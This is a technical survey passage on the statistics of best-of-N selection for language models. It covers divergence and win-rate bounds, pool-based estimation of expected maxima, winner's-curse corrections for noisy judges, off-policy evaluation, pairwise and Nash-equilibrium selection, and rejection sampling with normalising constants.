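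Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-N with sampling until a response exceeds a fixed score threshold. If a fraction w of responses exceeds the threshold, the threshold method takes 1/w draws on average, has a divergence of ln(1/w) and, without ties, has a win rate of 1 − w/2. To match best-of-64's win rate of 0.985, w must be 2/65. The threshold method then takes 32.5 draws on average, about half as many as best-of-64, but its divergence is 3.48 instead of 3.17. A developer who mainly wants to save compute might reasonably prefer the threshold method.

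A small divergence also limits the gain in expected score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a bound proportional to the square root of the divergence for rewards that are sub-Gaussian under the reference model. It follows from an inequality of Donsker and Varadhan. For any policy π with divergence D from the reference model and any λ > 0,

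λ·(E_π[r̂] − μ) ≤ D + ln E_ref[exp(λ(r̂ − μ))] ≤ D + s²λ²/2.

Dividing by λ and choosing the best λ gives a gain of at most s·√(2D). For best-of-64 this is 2.52s, which is closer to the exact Gaussian value of 2.34s than the earlier 2.88s. The bound is tighter because it replaces the ln N of the first derivation with ln N − (N − 1)/N, and the replacement requires independent candidates. In a later version of the paper, Mroueh and Nitsure extend the bound on the divergence of best-of-N to all f-divergences, which include Kullback–Leibler.

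| N | Winner's percentile at least (probability 0.95) | Win rate under the learned score at most | Divergence at most | Gain in expected score at most | Standard error of the average (Gaussian scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.829 | 0.941 | 1.84 | 1.92s | 0.250s |
| 64 | 0.954 | 0.985 | 3.17 | 2.52s | 0.125s |
| 256 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 4.55 | 3.02s | 0.063s |
| 1,024 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 5.93 | 3.44s | 0.031s |

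The square-root bound applies to every way of changing the policy, including reinforcement learning. For a given divergence, the policy with the highest expected score multiplies each response's probability by exp(r̂/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-N approaches this optimal policy as N grows if the rewards are bounded and some regularity conditions hold. In an example with only three responses, Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-N and the optimal policy produce clearly different distributions but almost the same win rate at each divergence.

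### Estimating the expected maximum from a pool

These limits show how high the winning score could be. Estimating its actual value on a given prompt requires sampling, and a batch of 64 responses yields only one observation of the maximum. With a pool of S stored responses, an evaluator can average the maximum over all C(S, N) subsets of size N, which gives a better estimate than splitting the pool into separate blocks of N and averaging the block maxima. Each subset consists of N independent draws, so this average, called a U-statistic, is an unbiased estimate of the expected maximum.

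Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool from lowest to highest score. The response at rank i is the maximum of a subset exactly when the other N − 1 members come from the i − 1 responses below it, so its weight in the average is

C(i − 1, N − 1)/C(S, N).

With four scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and N = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the estimate is 0.733. For pass-or-fail scores with c passes in the pool, the formula reduces to 1 − C(S − c, N)/C(S, N), which is the pass@k estimator. Computing the estimate takes little more than one sort. Parmas and colleagues report that a related computation on 10,000 rewards takes about a millisecond.

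The subsets overlap, so their maxima are not independent, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them directly. Hoeffding's own solution, which *Concentration Inequalities for U-Statistics* (2017) sets out with explicit constants, goes back to separate blocks. Shuffle the pool, cut it into ⌊S/N⌋ blocks of N, where the brackets mean rounding down, and average the block maxima. Averaging this result over all possible shuffles gives the U-statistic. Because the exponential function is convex, the exponential moment of the U-statistic is at most that of the average for a single shuffle, and this is an average of independent terms. The rest of Hoeffding's proof goes through unchanged, with the number of blocks as the sample size:

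t = R·√(ln(2/δ)/(2·⌊S/N⌋)).

For scores in [0,1], δ = 0.05 and S = 20,000, the deviation at N = 64 is 0.077. At N = 8,192 only two blocks fit, and the deviation is 0.960. Since the score and its expectation both lie between 0 and 1, a deviation this large gives almost no information about the prompt. Reducing it to 0.170 would take 64 blocks, or 524,288 responses.

Sharper inequalities do not make the guarantee useful. For samples drawn without replacement from a finite population, *Removing the floor from Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for finite-population U-statistics* (2026) proves the bounds with S/N in place of ⌊S/N⌋. Such samples approach independent draws as the population grows, so S/N should work here too. Using it raises the effective number of blocks from 2 to 2.44 and lowers the deviation to 0.87. Bernstein's inequality can be tighter when the variance is small, as it often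 is for maxima, but with two blocks its second term alone is 0.61 if a maximum may lie as far as 1 from its mean.

The weights show that the difficulty is real and not only a weakness of the proofs. With S = 20,000 and N = 8,192, the highest score in the pool has weight 0.41 and the top five together have 0.93, which leaves 0.07 for the other 19,995. Suppose each response scores 1 with probability 1/20,000 and 0 otherwise. The true expected maximum is then 0.34, but with probability 0.37 the pool contains no response that scores 1, in which case the estimate is 0. The estimate is 0.41 if the pool contains one such response and 0.65 if it contains two.

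Averaging over prompts restores a useful guarantee, but only for the mean over prompts. Each prompt's estimate is unbiased, so the errors of different prompts tend to cancel. A fixed benchmark of 100 prompts with two blocks each has 200 independent blocks, and Hoeffding's formula gives a deviation of 0.096 for the benchmark's mean. With 1,000 prompts, the deviation is 0.030. If the target is the mean over all prompts that users might send, each prompt counts as one independent observation, as before. The deviation is then 0.136 with 100 prompts and 0.043 with 1,000, for any pool size of at least N.

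Large pools are a poor use of samples for that second target. One hundred prompts with 20,000 responses each require two million responses. The same number covers 244 prompts with a single batch of 8,192 each, which reduces the deviation from 0.136 to 0.087. Neither design shows the evaluator which prompts gained from the larger N.

The cancellation requires unbiased estimates. Resampling batches from the pool with replacement gives the top response a weight of 0.34 instead of 0.41, because some draws repeat. This makes the estimate too low on average for every prompt where the scores vary, and adding prompts does not reduce this bias.

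### When the same noisy scores select and evaluate

With a noisy judge, even an unbiased estimate of the winning score overstates the winner's value (its expected score under the judge) because of the winner's curse. In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) study how to remove this bias and the drawbacks of doing so. They assume a pool of candidates with K judge scores each. Given the candidates, all scores are independent, and each candidate's scores are identically distributed. They estimate the value of a policy that takes N candidates and selects the one with the highest average over J fresh scores.

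Their method uses different scores to select a winner and to evaluate it. With K = 3 and J = 2, it selects a winner by the first two scores and evaluates it with the third. It then repeats this with each of the other two scores held out and averages the three results. The subset weights extend the calculation to all subsets of size N, with tied candidates sharing their weights equally.

A simulation used 40,000 pools of 16 candidates, with batches of N = 4 and true means between 0 and 1. Estimating the winner's value from the same scores used to select it overstated that value by 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the noise and on K. The holdout estimates differed from the truth by no more than simulation error would explain.

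More scores per candidate do not necessarily remove the bias. In another simulation, 8 candidates had true means between 0.2 and 0.8, the judge's noise had a standard deviation of 0.6, and the policy selected by a single score. Going from 4 scores per candidate to 8 reduced the typical error of the holdout method from 0.240 to 0.138, but reduced that of the method that reused the selecting scores only from 0.845 to 0.831. Another design scores every candidate once, picks the winner and uses the remaining calls to score only the winner. It takes 11 judge calls instead of the 32 needed to score every candidate 4 times, and for the same total number of calls its variance across prompts was about a fifth lower.

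Shah and Li prove that an evaluator with K scores per candidate can get an unbiased estimate of the value of a policy that selects by J scores per candidate, for every possible judge, only if J is smaller than K. The reason is clearest for a pass-or-fail judge. The expectation of anything computed from K scores per candidate is a polynomial of degree at most K in each candidate's pass rate. The policy's value has degree J + 1, because J scores decide the winner and the winner's own pass rate then multiplies the result. If the policy selects by all K scores, one fresh score for the winner is enough to give an unbiased estimate.

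More scores can make selection worse, so the value for K − 1 scores is not always a cautious estimate of the value for K. For example, if two candidates have means 0 and 0.5 and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the expected value of selection falls from 0.375 with one score to 0.344 with the average of two.

Removing the bias also increases the variance. For Gaussian noise and J = K − 1, the worst-case mean squared error of the best unbiased estimator shrinks as σ²/√K, while biased estimators can achieve σ²/K. With two equally good candidates and K = 16, Shah and Li's formulas give an error of 0.118σ² for the holdout method and 0.063σ² for the simple method of reporting the higher average. At K = 1,024, the holdout method's error is about eight times the simple method's. The simple method has little bias here because there are only two candidates. With larger pools, either method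 can have the smaller error. In simulations with 16 scores per candidate and pools of 8 equally good candidates, the holdout method had an error of 0.045 and the simple method 0.080 when each batch contained 4 candidates. When each batch contained all 8, the errors were 0.182 for the holdout method and 0.150 for the simple method.

If J stays fixed while K grows, the mean squared error shrinks to zero despite the extra variance. For scores in a range of width R, the error is at most R²(J + 1)²/(4K), whether the pool contains 64 candidates or 8,192. With J = 1, K = 64 and R = 1, this bound is 0.016.

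Shah and Li's proofs use the same sub-Gaussian bound on the maximum to limit how much quality is lost to judge noise. If the policy selects the candidate with the highest average of J scores, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the winner's mean score is on average at most σ·√(2·ln(N)/J) below that of the best candidate in the batch. For N = 64, σ = 0.1 and J = 16, the loss is at most about 0.072.

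The holdout estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if repeated scores of the same response are independent. If the judge makes the same error about a response on several calls, the held-out score contains that error too. In a simulation, the holdout estimate was too high by 0.039 when the noise in scores of the same candidate had a correlation of 0.1, and by 0.236 when the correlation was 0.8. Shah and Li's experiments all use synthetic scores, so they don't show how correlated the errors of real judges are. An evaluator can partly check for such correlation by scoring some winners again in separate sessions.

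### Estimating true quality from logged responses

Measuring the winner's true quality requires observing the true reward, which is often recorded for only one response per prompt, the one a user received. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, also from October 2026, estimates the true reward of best-of-N from such records. The evaluator can draw more responses from the reference model but cannot see their probabilities.

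If the logged responses came from the reference model, multiplying each one's true reward by its density ratio, described above, and averaging over prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the expected true reward of best-of-N. The ratio depends only on how many fresh responses score below the logged one or tie with it, so a pool of scored responses is enough to estimate it without bias. The same pool works for every N up to the pool's size plus one.

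The drawback is high variance, because most logged responses get a ratio close to zero and a few get one close to N. For continuous scores, the mean square of N·q^(N−1) is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. By this calculation, 3,973 prompts at N = 256 carry about as much information as 31 equally weighted ones. The figure measured in the paper is about 25.

To reduce the variance, the estimator adds a model that predicts true rewards. For each prompt it computes

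(average predicted reward of the winner over all subsets of size N) + (density ratio) × (observed reward − predicted reward).

When the predictions are good, the second term is small and the few large ratios do less harm. The estimate remains unbiased even when the predictions are poor, because the second term corrects them on average. Unbiasedness requires that neither the scorer nor the predictor was trained on the logged data, and that distinct responses get distinct scores. The confidence intervals rely on the central limit theorem for a fixed N and a growing number of prompts.

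The experiments use GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with three small reference models and two reward models. The researchers stored 512 responses to each problem and revealed whether the answer was correct for one response to each of 3,973 problems. They repeated this 500 times. At N = 256, the average error of the combined estimator was at most 0.008 in all six pairings of reference model and reward model. But its nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy in only 75 to 90 percent of repetitions, which is unsurprising given that the sample was equivalent to 25 prompts. Weighting the observed rewards without a predictor raised coverage to 92 to 95 percent, but the intervals were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide.

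Using the predictions alone gave the smallest total error at N = 256 in all six pairings. For Qwen3.5-4B with the weaker reward model, OASST, the typical error was 0.018, compared with 0.058 for the combined estimator. But nearly all of that error was bias, and the intervals around the predictions never contained the true accuracy. Predictions alone may therefore be enough for a rough estimate, but they can't support a claim that a particular N improves on the reference model.

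For Qwen3.5-4B with OASST, no N above 1 improved accuracy over a single draw. Best-of-256 lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, even though the selected responses had higher learned scores. Choosing the N with the highest estimated accuracy led to a harmful choice in 73 percent of repetitions. The paper therefore proposes a more cautious rule, which computes lower confidence bounds on the improvement over a single draw that hold simultaneously for all candidate values of N. The rule picks the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is positive. This reduced harmful choices to 14 percent of repetitions and the average loss from 0.82 to 0.19 points. When selection works well, the cautious rule gives up some of the gain. With Gemma-2-2B and the stronger Skywork reward model, best-of-256 raised accuracy by 23.7 points, while the cautious rule raised it by 20.6.

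## Averages of pairwise comparisons with reference-model samples

A general preference model compares two responses at a time, so it gives best-of-N no single score to maximize. The usual substitute is to compare each candidate with the rest of its batch. Write P̂(y ≻ y′) for the preference model's probability that y is better than y′ on the fixed prompt. The estimated win rate of candidate i is its average over the other N − 1 candidates:

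Ŵ_i = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} P̂(y_i ≻ y_j).

The opponents are independent draws from the reference model, so this average estimates

W(y_i) = E[P̂(y_i ≻ y′)], with y′ a fresh response from π_ref.

The average Ŵ_i estimates candidate i's win rate against the reference model according to the preference model, which people may not agree with. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, call the rule that returns the candidate with the highest Ŵ_i "Borda Best-of-N", after a voting method. Sriraman and Block note that win rates and expected rewards are equal up to a constant factor when rewards are pass or fail. In that case, a passing response has a win rate exactly 0.5 above that of a failing one, whatever the pass rate.

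Selection depends on all N estimates, so a useful bound must hold for all of them at once.

### Preferences that come from a score

Suppose that the response with the higher reward-model score always wins and that no scores tie. A candidate's estimated win rate is then the share of opponents with lower scores. Apart from a difference of at most 1/N, this is the value at r̂(y_i) of the empirical distribution function F_N, where F_N(s) is the share of the batch that scores s or less. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest gap between F_N and the true distribution function F_x at any score:

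P(sup_s |F_N(s) − F_x(s)| > t) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nt²).

At N = 64 and δ = 0.05 the deviation is 0.170, the same as Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single threshold chosen in advance. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved their inequality in 1956 with an unspecified constant in front of the exponential, and Massart found the best constant in 1990.

Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, gives an argument that makes it clear why covering every score costs nothing extra. Hoeffding's proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential at one threshold. Reeve defines a similar quantity at every threshold s:

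M(s) = (1 + λ/F_x(s))^(N·F_N(s)) / (1 + λ)^N.

M has expectation 1 at every threshold. When the threshold falls from s₁ to s₀, each score below s₁ also lies below s₀ with probability F_x(s₀)/F_x(s₁). A binomial calculation then shows that the expected value of M at s₀, given its value at s₁, equals its value at s₁, so M is a martingale as the threshold falls. By Doob's maximal inequality, the probability that M reaches 1/δ at some threshold is at most δ, the same bound that Markov's inequality gives at a single threshold.

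Under Bradley–Terry preferences, the lower-scoring response sometimes wins. The win probability σ(r̂(y_i) − r̂(y_j)) is the probability that r̂(y_j) is less than r̂(y_i) plus a random shift with a logistic distribution. The average over opponents is therefore an average of values of F_N at shifted scores, so its error can't exceed the largest gap between F_N and F_x. The deviation of 0.170 also applies here, again up to 1/N.

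The errors are smaller at high scores. By Reeve's bound, with probability at least 0.95, F_N exceeds F_x by no more than 0.077 at any score from the 90th percentile up, compared with 0.153 for the one-sided bound over all scores. Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, bound the error in both directions by √(Δ·min{F_x(s), 1 − F_x(s)}), where Δ depends on N and the failure probability, and show that this bound is optimal up to constants.

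### General preference models

Without a score, no threshold separates the opponents a candidate beats from those it loses to, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality does not apply. But we can fix one candidate and treat the other N − 1 as independent draws. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of that candidate's estimate, and a union bound over the N candidates gives

t = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2(N − 1))),

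or 0.250 at N = 64. The estimates depend on one another, because each comparison counts for both candidates, but the union bound allows for this.

Write î for the candidate with the highest estimate and i* for the one with the highest W. If every estimate is within t of its expectation, then

W(y_î) ≥ Ŵ_î − t ≥ Ŵ_i* − t ≥ W(y_i*) − 2t.

Selection therefore loses at most 2t relative to the best candidate in the batch. At N = 64 this bound is 0.50, which is too large to be useful. If the best candidate has a win rate of 0.98, the selected one is guaranteed only 0.48, while a random response from the reference model averages 0.5. At N = 1,024 the bound is 0.144. Reducing it to 0.10 takes about 2,290 candidates and 2.6 million comparisons.

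A stronger claim is possible when one response in the batch beats all the others. If the preference model favors a response over a share q of the reference model's responses, it favors that response over all 63 opponents with probability q^63. Since 64·q^63 equals 0.05 at q = 0.893, we can say with 95 percent confidence that a candidate that beats all the others would beat at least 89.3 percent of the reference model's responses. If the preferences come from a score, the figure is 95.4 percent.

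### Ranks that are closer together than the errors

When a score decides every comparison, neighboring candidates in a batch of 64 have estimated win rates 0.016 apart. The bounds allow errors of 0.170 or 0.250. In general, the gaps between neighbors are about 1/N and the errors are about 1/√N, so the errors grow relative to the gaps as the batch gets larger.

When scores are exact, comparing all candidates with the same batch of reference samples does not harm selection. A candidate with a higher score beats every reference sample that a lower-scoring candidate beats. If the batch happens to contain weak samples, the estimates of neighboring candidates rise together and their order stays the same. The highest-scoring candidate therefore always has the highest estimated win rate, even though the batch gives only a rough estimate of that win rate.

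Noisy comparisons add a separate error to each candidate's average. Suppose the candidates have a true order, and a judge compares each pair once and picks the better response with probability 0.75. The expected averages of neighboring candidates differ by only 0.008, while the noise in each average has a standard deviation of 0.055. The second-best candidate has a higher average than the best about 46 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

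Estimating win rates from fewer opponents causes the same problem, even when every comparison is correct. If each of 64 candidates is compared with 5 others drawn at random from the batch, about 11 candidates win all their comparisons. The best candidate is always among them, but a random pick from the 11 is on average near the 85th percentile, compared with the 98.5th for the best.

How much the number of comparisons matters depends on the task. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, tested selection by average win rate on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. With 16 candidates, comparing each one with 4 or 5 random opponents gave about the same accuracy as comparing every pair. Selection succeeds on such a question if it picks any correct answer, and several of the 16 may be correct.

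### A cycle of three types

Suppose the reference model writes type A half the time, type B 30 percent of the time and type C 20 percent. The preference model favors A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.9, and gives 0.5 for two responses of the same type. The win rates against the reference model are

- W(A) = 0.5·0.5 + 0.3·0.9 + 0.2·0.1 = 0.54
- W(B) = 0.5·0.1 + 0.3·0.5 + 0.2·0.9 = 0.38
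- W(C) = 0.5·0.9 + 0.3·0.1 + 0.2·0.5 = 0.58

C comes first because it beats A, the response sampled most often from the reference model. If A and B swapped shares, A would come first with an average win rate of 0.62, even though the pairwise preferences would not change. Which response has the highest average win rate therefore depends on the reference model.

Exact comparisons no longer guarantee the right order, because a change in the mix of opponents helps some types and hurts others. In this example, C's estimated win rate is above A's exactly when less than a third of the batch is of type B. Type B exceeds a third in 26 percent of batches at N = 64 and in about 1 percent at N = 1,024, and A then ranks above C. This mistake lowers the win rate by only 0.04, while the general guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.50.

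### Knockout selection

Comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 2,016 at N = 64. A knockout tournament takes only 63, because each match eliminates one candidate. In the balanced version, which Chen and colleagues analyze, candidates meet in random pairs and the winners advance, so 64 candidates need six rounds. In the sequential version, the current winner meets the remaining candidates one at a time in random order. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) proposes comparing all pairs when an application needs a rating for every response, and running a knockout when it needs only the best one.

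If exact scores decide the matches, every format returns the same candidate, but the format matters when comparisons can go wrong. Suppose the best candidate wins each match with probability 0.9. In the balanced version it has to win six matches, which happens with probability 0.53. In the sequential version it may have to win as many as 63, and its probability of winning the tournament, averaged over its place in the order, is 0.14. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016) proves for a special case that playing one match per round is the worst format for the strongest player, and conjectures the same in general.

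Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces the errors. If a single comparison picks the better response with probability at least p > ½, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of K independent repetitions to exp(−2K(p − ½)²). When m matches all have to come out right, a union bound shows that it is enough to take

K = ln(m/δ)/(2(p − ½)²),

rounded up. In a balanced knockout, m is the number of rounds. When all pairs meet, it is the best candidate's own N − 1 matches: if that candidate wins them all, every rival has at least one loss. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves a more general version for batches with several acceptable responses. If every comparison between an acceptable and an unacceptable response comes out right, each acceptable one beats all B unacceptable ones, while an unacceptable one beats at most B − 1. The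 response with the most wins is then acceptable, however the other comparisons turn out.

For N = 64, p = 0.75 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Method | Pairs compared | Matches that must come out right | Repetitions per pair | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced knockout | 63 | 6 | 39 | 2,457 |
| Sequential knockout | 63 | up to 63 | 58 | 3,654 |
| All pairs, most wins | 2,016 | 63 | 58 | 116,928 |

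The bound of 0.250 on the estimated win rates holds even if the judge compares each pair only once. As long as each comparison has fresh noise, a candidate's results against its opponents are still independent draws between 0 and 1 with expectation W. Repeated comparisons are needed only to identify the best candidate.

Close rivals take many more comparisons to separate. At p = 0.55 the balanced knockout needs 958 repetitions per pair instead of 39. Fewer comparisons are needed to find a candidate that no other beats with probability above ½ + ε. According to *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a knockout algorithm by Falahatgar and colleagues does this with a total of order (N/ε²)·(1 + ln(1/δ)) comparisons. It assumes strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c at least as clearly as in either of those matches, which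 rules out cycles. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices*, prove a similar rate, also proportional to N/ε², when each choice reflects hidden utilities plus independent noise. Their ε is a difference in utility, and their rate is close to the best possible.

Repeating comparisons also matters less when many candidates are good enough. Chen and colleagues show that with one comparison per match, if a share q of the candidates in one round is correct, the share in the next is at least q + (2p − 1)(q − q²). Starting from 10 percent correct and p = 0.75, six rounds raise the probability of a correct winner to at least 0.64, and ten rounds, which require 1,024 candidates, raise it to at least 0.95.

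Neither knockout nor average win rate is always better. Chen and colleagues describe a case that favors the knockout. Suppose the reference model writes a correct answer 1 percent of the time, a subtly wrong one 1 percent of the time, and otherwise poor answers that lose equally often to both. If the judge prefers the correct answer to the subtly wrong one with probability 0.8, their average win rates differ by only 0.006, because few reference samples are either of these two answers. When the two are compared directly, 17 repeated comparisons are enough to identify the correct one with probability 0.95.

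Cycles can mislead a knockout badly. In the example with types A, B and C, suppose that repetitions make the favored type win every match. The probability that each type wins a balanced knockout then depends on N:

| N | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 14% | 32% |
| 64 | 7% | 23% | 70% |
| 1,024 | 6% | 90% | 4% |

With 1,024 candidates, the knockout nearly always returns a B response, although B has the lowest win rate against the reference model. C responses first eliminate most of the A responses. B responses then eliminate the C responses, since few A responses remain to beat them. Selection by average win rate returns a C response in about 99 percent of batches this size.

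On real questions the two methods seem to work about equally well. On GPQA, with a mixture of Llama3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, selecting by average win rate raised accuracy from 45 to 53 percent at N = 16, and a knockout raised it from 45 to 55 percent at N = 64. When both methods chose from the same candidates, each was slightly more accurate in some cases. With 16 candidates and four comparisons per pair, average win rates took 480 comparisons per question and the knockout took 60, so the knockout looks like the better first choice for questions with a correct answer.

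### Choosing an equilibrium instead of a winner

In a cycle, something beats every fixed choice. C wins 58 percent of comparisons with the reference model's responses, but B beats C 90 percent of the time. Hosseini and colleagues therefore choose at random from the batch, with probabilities that protect against the strongest opponent. Their Best-of-Nash algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw N candidates from the reference model.
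2. Ask the preference model about every pair, which takes N(N − 1)/2 queries.
3. Solve a linear program for the probabilities over the candidates that make the lowest win probability against any single candidate as high as possible.

The result is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which two players each pick a candidate and the preference model determines the winner. In the example, the equilibrium gives each type probability 1/3 and wins half the time against any opponent, including the reference model, so it gives up C's advantage of 0.08. It is therefore a poor choice if the aim is to improve on the reference model, but a good one if the responses will face unknown competitors.

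Hosseini and colleagues measure quality by the duality gap, which is the highest win probability that any opponent has against a policy minus the lowest win probability that the policy has against any opponent. It is 0 at the equilibrium and 0.8 for always returning C. Their guarantee depends on ε, the root-mean-square difference between learned and true preference probabilities over pairs of reference-model responses, and on C_uni, the largest coverage value of any policy. The worst policy always gives the reference model's rarest response, so C_uni is 1 divided by that response's probability. The duality gap under the true preferences is at most

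3·ε·C_uni once N ≥ 4·ln(2/ε)·C_uni.

The proof starts from the fact that no candidate in the batch beats the equilibrium under the learned preferences. Replacing learned with true preferences costs at most ε·C_uni. The condition on N makes it unlikely that the strongest opponent is missing from the batch. The bound contains no 1/√N term, so once N is large enough, only the preference model's error remains.

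No algorithm that relies on the same learned preferences can do much better in the worst case. Hosseini and colleagues construct two possible sets of true preferences that are equally far from the learned ones but have different best responses. An algorithm that uses only the learned preferences cannot distinguish the two, so for one of them its gap is at least ε·C_uni/(2√2). The construction uses equally likely responses and a small ε.

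The assumptions are very strong for language models. If the three types were the only possible responses, C_uni would be 5, and with ε = 0.02 the gap would be at most 0.30 for N ≥ 93. But if some reply has a probability of one in a million, the condition requires about 18 million samples and the bound on the gap is 60,000, although the gap can never exceed 1. The condition on N requires a batch large enough to contain even the rarest response about 18 times on average, and no practical batch of open-ended text is close to that large.

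The experiments use N = 64, so something else must explain their results. Hosseini and colleagues sampled from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, and a separate language model judged the outputs against reference answers.

| Dataset | Single sample | Highest estimated win rate | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
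| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

With 100 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the differences between the last two columns are weak evidence for the equilibrium. In 73.8 percent of the batches examined, the candidate with the highest estimated win rate also beat every other candidate. In those batches, the equilibrium puts all its probability on that candidate, so both rules return the same response.

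In a separate test on HelpSteer2 with 128 candidates, Best-of-Nash reached 68 percent and ordinary best-of-N with a Bradley–Terry reward model reached 64 percent, with both models trained the same way on the same data. The test did not include selection by estimated win rate, so the gain may come from the pairwise preference model rather than the equilibrium.

Hosseini and colleagues also propose a faster algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, which replaces the linear program with repeated small updates. Its bound is 5·ε·C_uni, and its win rates were 0.4 to 2.1 points below those of Best-of-Nash on the three datasets. It still needs a query for every pair of candidates.

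## Estimating normalising constants from N samples

Best-of-Nash picks a candidate at random, with probabilities that come from a preference model. A reward model allows a simpler random choice, which favours high-scoring responses but does not always pick the top one. These softer versions of best-of-N reweight the reference model, so that the target probability of each response y is π_ref(y | x)·w(y), where the weight w(y) rises with the score.

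The weight is the density ratio of the new policy to the reference model. The new probabilities must sum to one, so the weights must have mean one over the reference model's responses. Developers usually start from a function of the score that does not satisfy this, such as exp(r̂/β), and have to divide it by its mean, which is the normalising constant. Computing this constant exactly would require summing over every response the reference model could write, so in practice developers estimate it with an average over N samples. Best-of-N does not need this estimate because it only compares scores.

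### How many samples are enough

Suppose the weights lie between 0 and B and have mean one. Since w² never exceeds B·w, the mean of w² is at most B, and so is the variance. Bernstein's inequality with a deviation of 1/2 then gives

P(|(1/N)·Σ w(y_i) − 1| ≥ 1/2) ≤ 2·exp(−3N/(28B)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the average weight therefore lies between 1/2 and 3/2 once

N ≥ (28/3)·B·ln(2/δ).

At δ = 0.05, this is about 34 samples per unit of B. For B = 1,000, it is 34,400 samples, while Hoeffding's inequality would require 7.4 million because it does not account for how rare large weights must be if the mean is one.

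No better rate in B is possible. If the weight is B with probability 1/B and 0 otherwise, the probability that all N weights in a batch are zero is about exp(−N/B). For B = 10 and N = 64 this almost never happens, but the average weight still falls outside 1/2 to 3/2 in 21 percent of batches.

Even a perfect estimate of the constant would not remove the need for samples. Any rule that returns one of N candidates, including best-of-N, has density ratios of at most N. If the target policy has weights w above N, the total variation distance between the rule's output distribution and the target is at least the mean excess, E[max(w − N, 0)]. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses.

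### Exponential and chi-squared weights

Two common choices of weights come from maximizing the expected score minus β times a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence leads to weights proportional to exp(r̂/β), as described earlier. Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence instead, which is half the mean of (w − 1)². The marginal penalty is then linear in the weight instead of logarithmic, and the solution is

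w(y) = max{(r̂(y) − λ)/β, 0},

with the threshold λ chosen to make the mean weight one. Responses that score below λ get probability zero.

The largest weights differ enormously. If scores lie between 0 and R, exponential weights can approach exp(R/β), which happens when nearly all responses score close to 0. For chi-squared weights, the mean of (r̂ − λ)/β without the cutoff is at most one, so λ is at least μ − β, where μ is the mean score. No weight can then exceed 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the worst cases are:

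| β | Largest exponential weight | Samples needed | Largest chi-squared weight | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 255 | 3 | 104 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 5,110 | 6 | 207 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 758,000 | 11 | 379 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 17 billion | 21 | 724 |

The table somewhat overstates the advantage of the chi-squared weights, because the same β changes the two policies by different amounts. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, exponential weights raise the expected score from 0.5 to 0.90, while chi-squared weights raise it to 0.85. The chi-squared weights need β = 0.045 to reach 0.90. Their largest value is then 6.7, compared with 10 for the exponential weights, so neither choice needs many samples on such a prompt.

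With exponential weights, the normalising constant is hard to estimate when high scores are rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 scores 1, the rest score 0, and β = 0.1. The normalising constant is 23, but 94 percent of batches of 64 contain no high-scoring response and give an estimate of 1. The target policy returns a high-scoring response 96 percent of the time, while a rule that picks from 64 samples can do so at most 6.2 percent of the time.

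### Rejection sampling

One way to sample from a reweighted policy is to draw a response from the reference model, accept it with probability w(y)/M, and repeat until the first acceptance. If no weight exceeds M, the accepted response follows the target distribution exactly. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/M, so the procedure takes M attempts on average. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) use this method as a baseline in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* and note that its running time scales with the largest density ratio.

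For exponential weights, a developer who knows the top of the score range, R, can accept a response y with probability exp((r̂(y) − R)/β) and needs no normalising constant. But if no response to the prompt scores above 0.6, setting R = 1 at β = 0.1 takes on average about 55 (e⁴) times as many attempts as setting R = 0.6.

If the developer knows only an upper bound M on the density ratio, they must estimate the normalising constant from samples. Write u(y) for the weight before normalisation and Ẑ for its average over a first batch. By the result above, (28/3)·M·ln(4/δ) samples put Ẑ between half and one and a half times the true constant with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The developer can then accept fresh responses with probability u(y)/(2MẐ), which is valid because this probability cannot exceed one. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/(3M), so another 3M·ln(2/δ) attempts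 are enough to accept a response with probability at least 1 − δ/2. For δ = 0.05, the total is about 520 samples when M = 10 and 1.14 million when M = 22,026.

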